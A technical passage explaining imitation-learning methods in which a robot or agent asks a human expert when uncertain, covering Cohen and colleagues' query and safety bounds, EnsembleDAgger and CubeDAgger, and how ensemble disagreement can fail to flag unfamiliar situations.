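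Because the sum stays finite however long the robot runs, questions must become rarer, though they need not stop.

The bound is far too loose to predict how many questions the robot will ask. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 candidate policies, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If all candidates start with equal weight, the bound on the sum is 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about 12,300 steps in each run, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of requests alone.

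Another of their theorems shows that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the expert in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator, however bad the event is. This bound is similarly loose. In the travel example, it is informative only for events with a probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), including events that the expert would never cause.

This approach depends on the expert's policy being among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. In the example of the operator who slows down only for the canteen, all five remaining policies go slow in section 15, so the robot would go slow there without asking and never get the answer that would rule out all five.

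The engineers also have to estimate w to choose α, and they need enough computing power to weight the candidates. In theory, the candidates could be all programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input, with more weight on shorter programs. Cohen and colleagues point out that the imitator is then computable, but that doesn't make it practical, because there are already about a trillion strings of 40 bits and most useful programs are much longer. The travel example needs little computing power only because each candidate consists of 12 independent choices among three values, so 36 numbers are enough to store all 531,441 weights.

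### Ensembles of neural networks

For neural networks, engineers can approximate the set of candidates with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same demonstrations from different initial weights. EnsembleDAgger, which Menda and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds an ensemble to DAgger. According to *DISEIL* (2026), the expert takes over in such methods when a measure of uncertainty crosses a threshold, and the learner then also trains on the expert's actions. EnsembleDAgger's measure combines the variance of the networks' proposed actions with the gap between the learner's action and the expert's. Cohen and colleagues note that the method made the learner more robust but queried the expert much more than an earlier method had.

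*CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that the threshold is difficult to choose in advance. It therefore trains the networks to keep their disagreement within specified limits. This also prevents them from all matching the expert perfectly, which would remove their variety.

A more serious problem is that none of the networks may act like the expert in a new state. They share demonstrations and inductive biases, so they can all make the same mistake. For the network with two weights, whether the robot asks the expert depends on how the engineers code a dry floor. If they code it as −1, training runs split evenly over what to do on a wet floor, so ten networks disagree with probability 99.8% and the robot asks. If they code it as 0, almost every run learns to go fast, so the ten networks agree and the robot drives onto the wet floor without asking.

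In practice, an ensemble's members may also disagree too little to trigger a call to the expert. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studies learners that receive a negative reward when an ensemble's variance exceeds a threshold based on the expert's data. For one type of learner, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so the reward was almost always positive. Engineers who used the same signal to decide when to call the expert would have made few calls. The learner may have stayed close to the demonstrated states, but the engineers couldn't have confirmed that from the variance alone.

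They could find out by sometimes asking the expert when the networks agree. If they make 300 such checks at randomly chosen steps and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the actions the robot takes without asking are wrong in that building. To test how the robot behaves on a wet floor, they may have to wet the floor deliberately.
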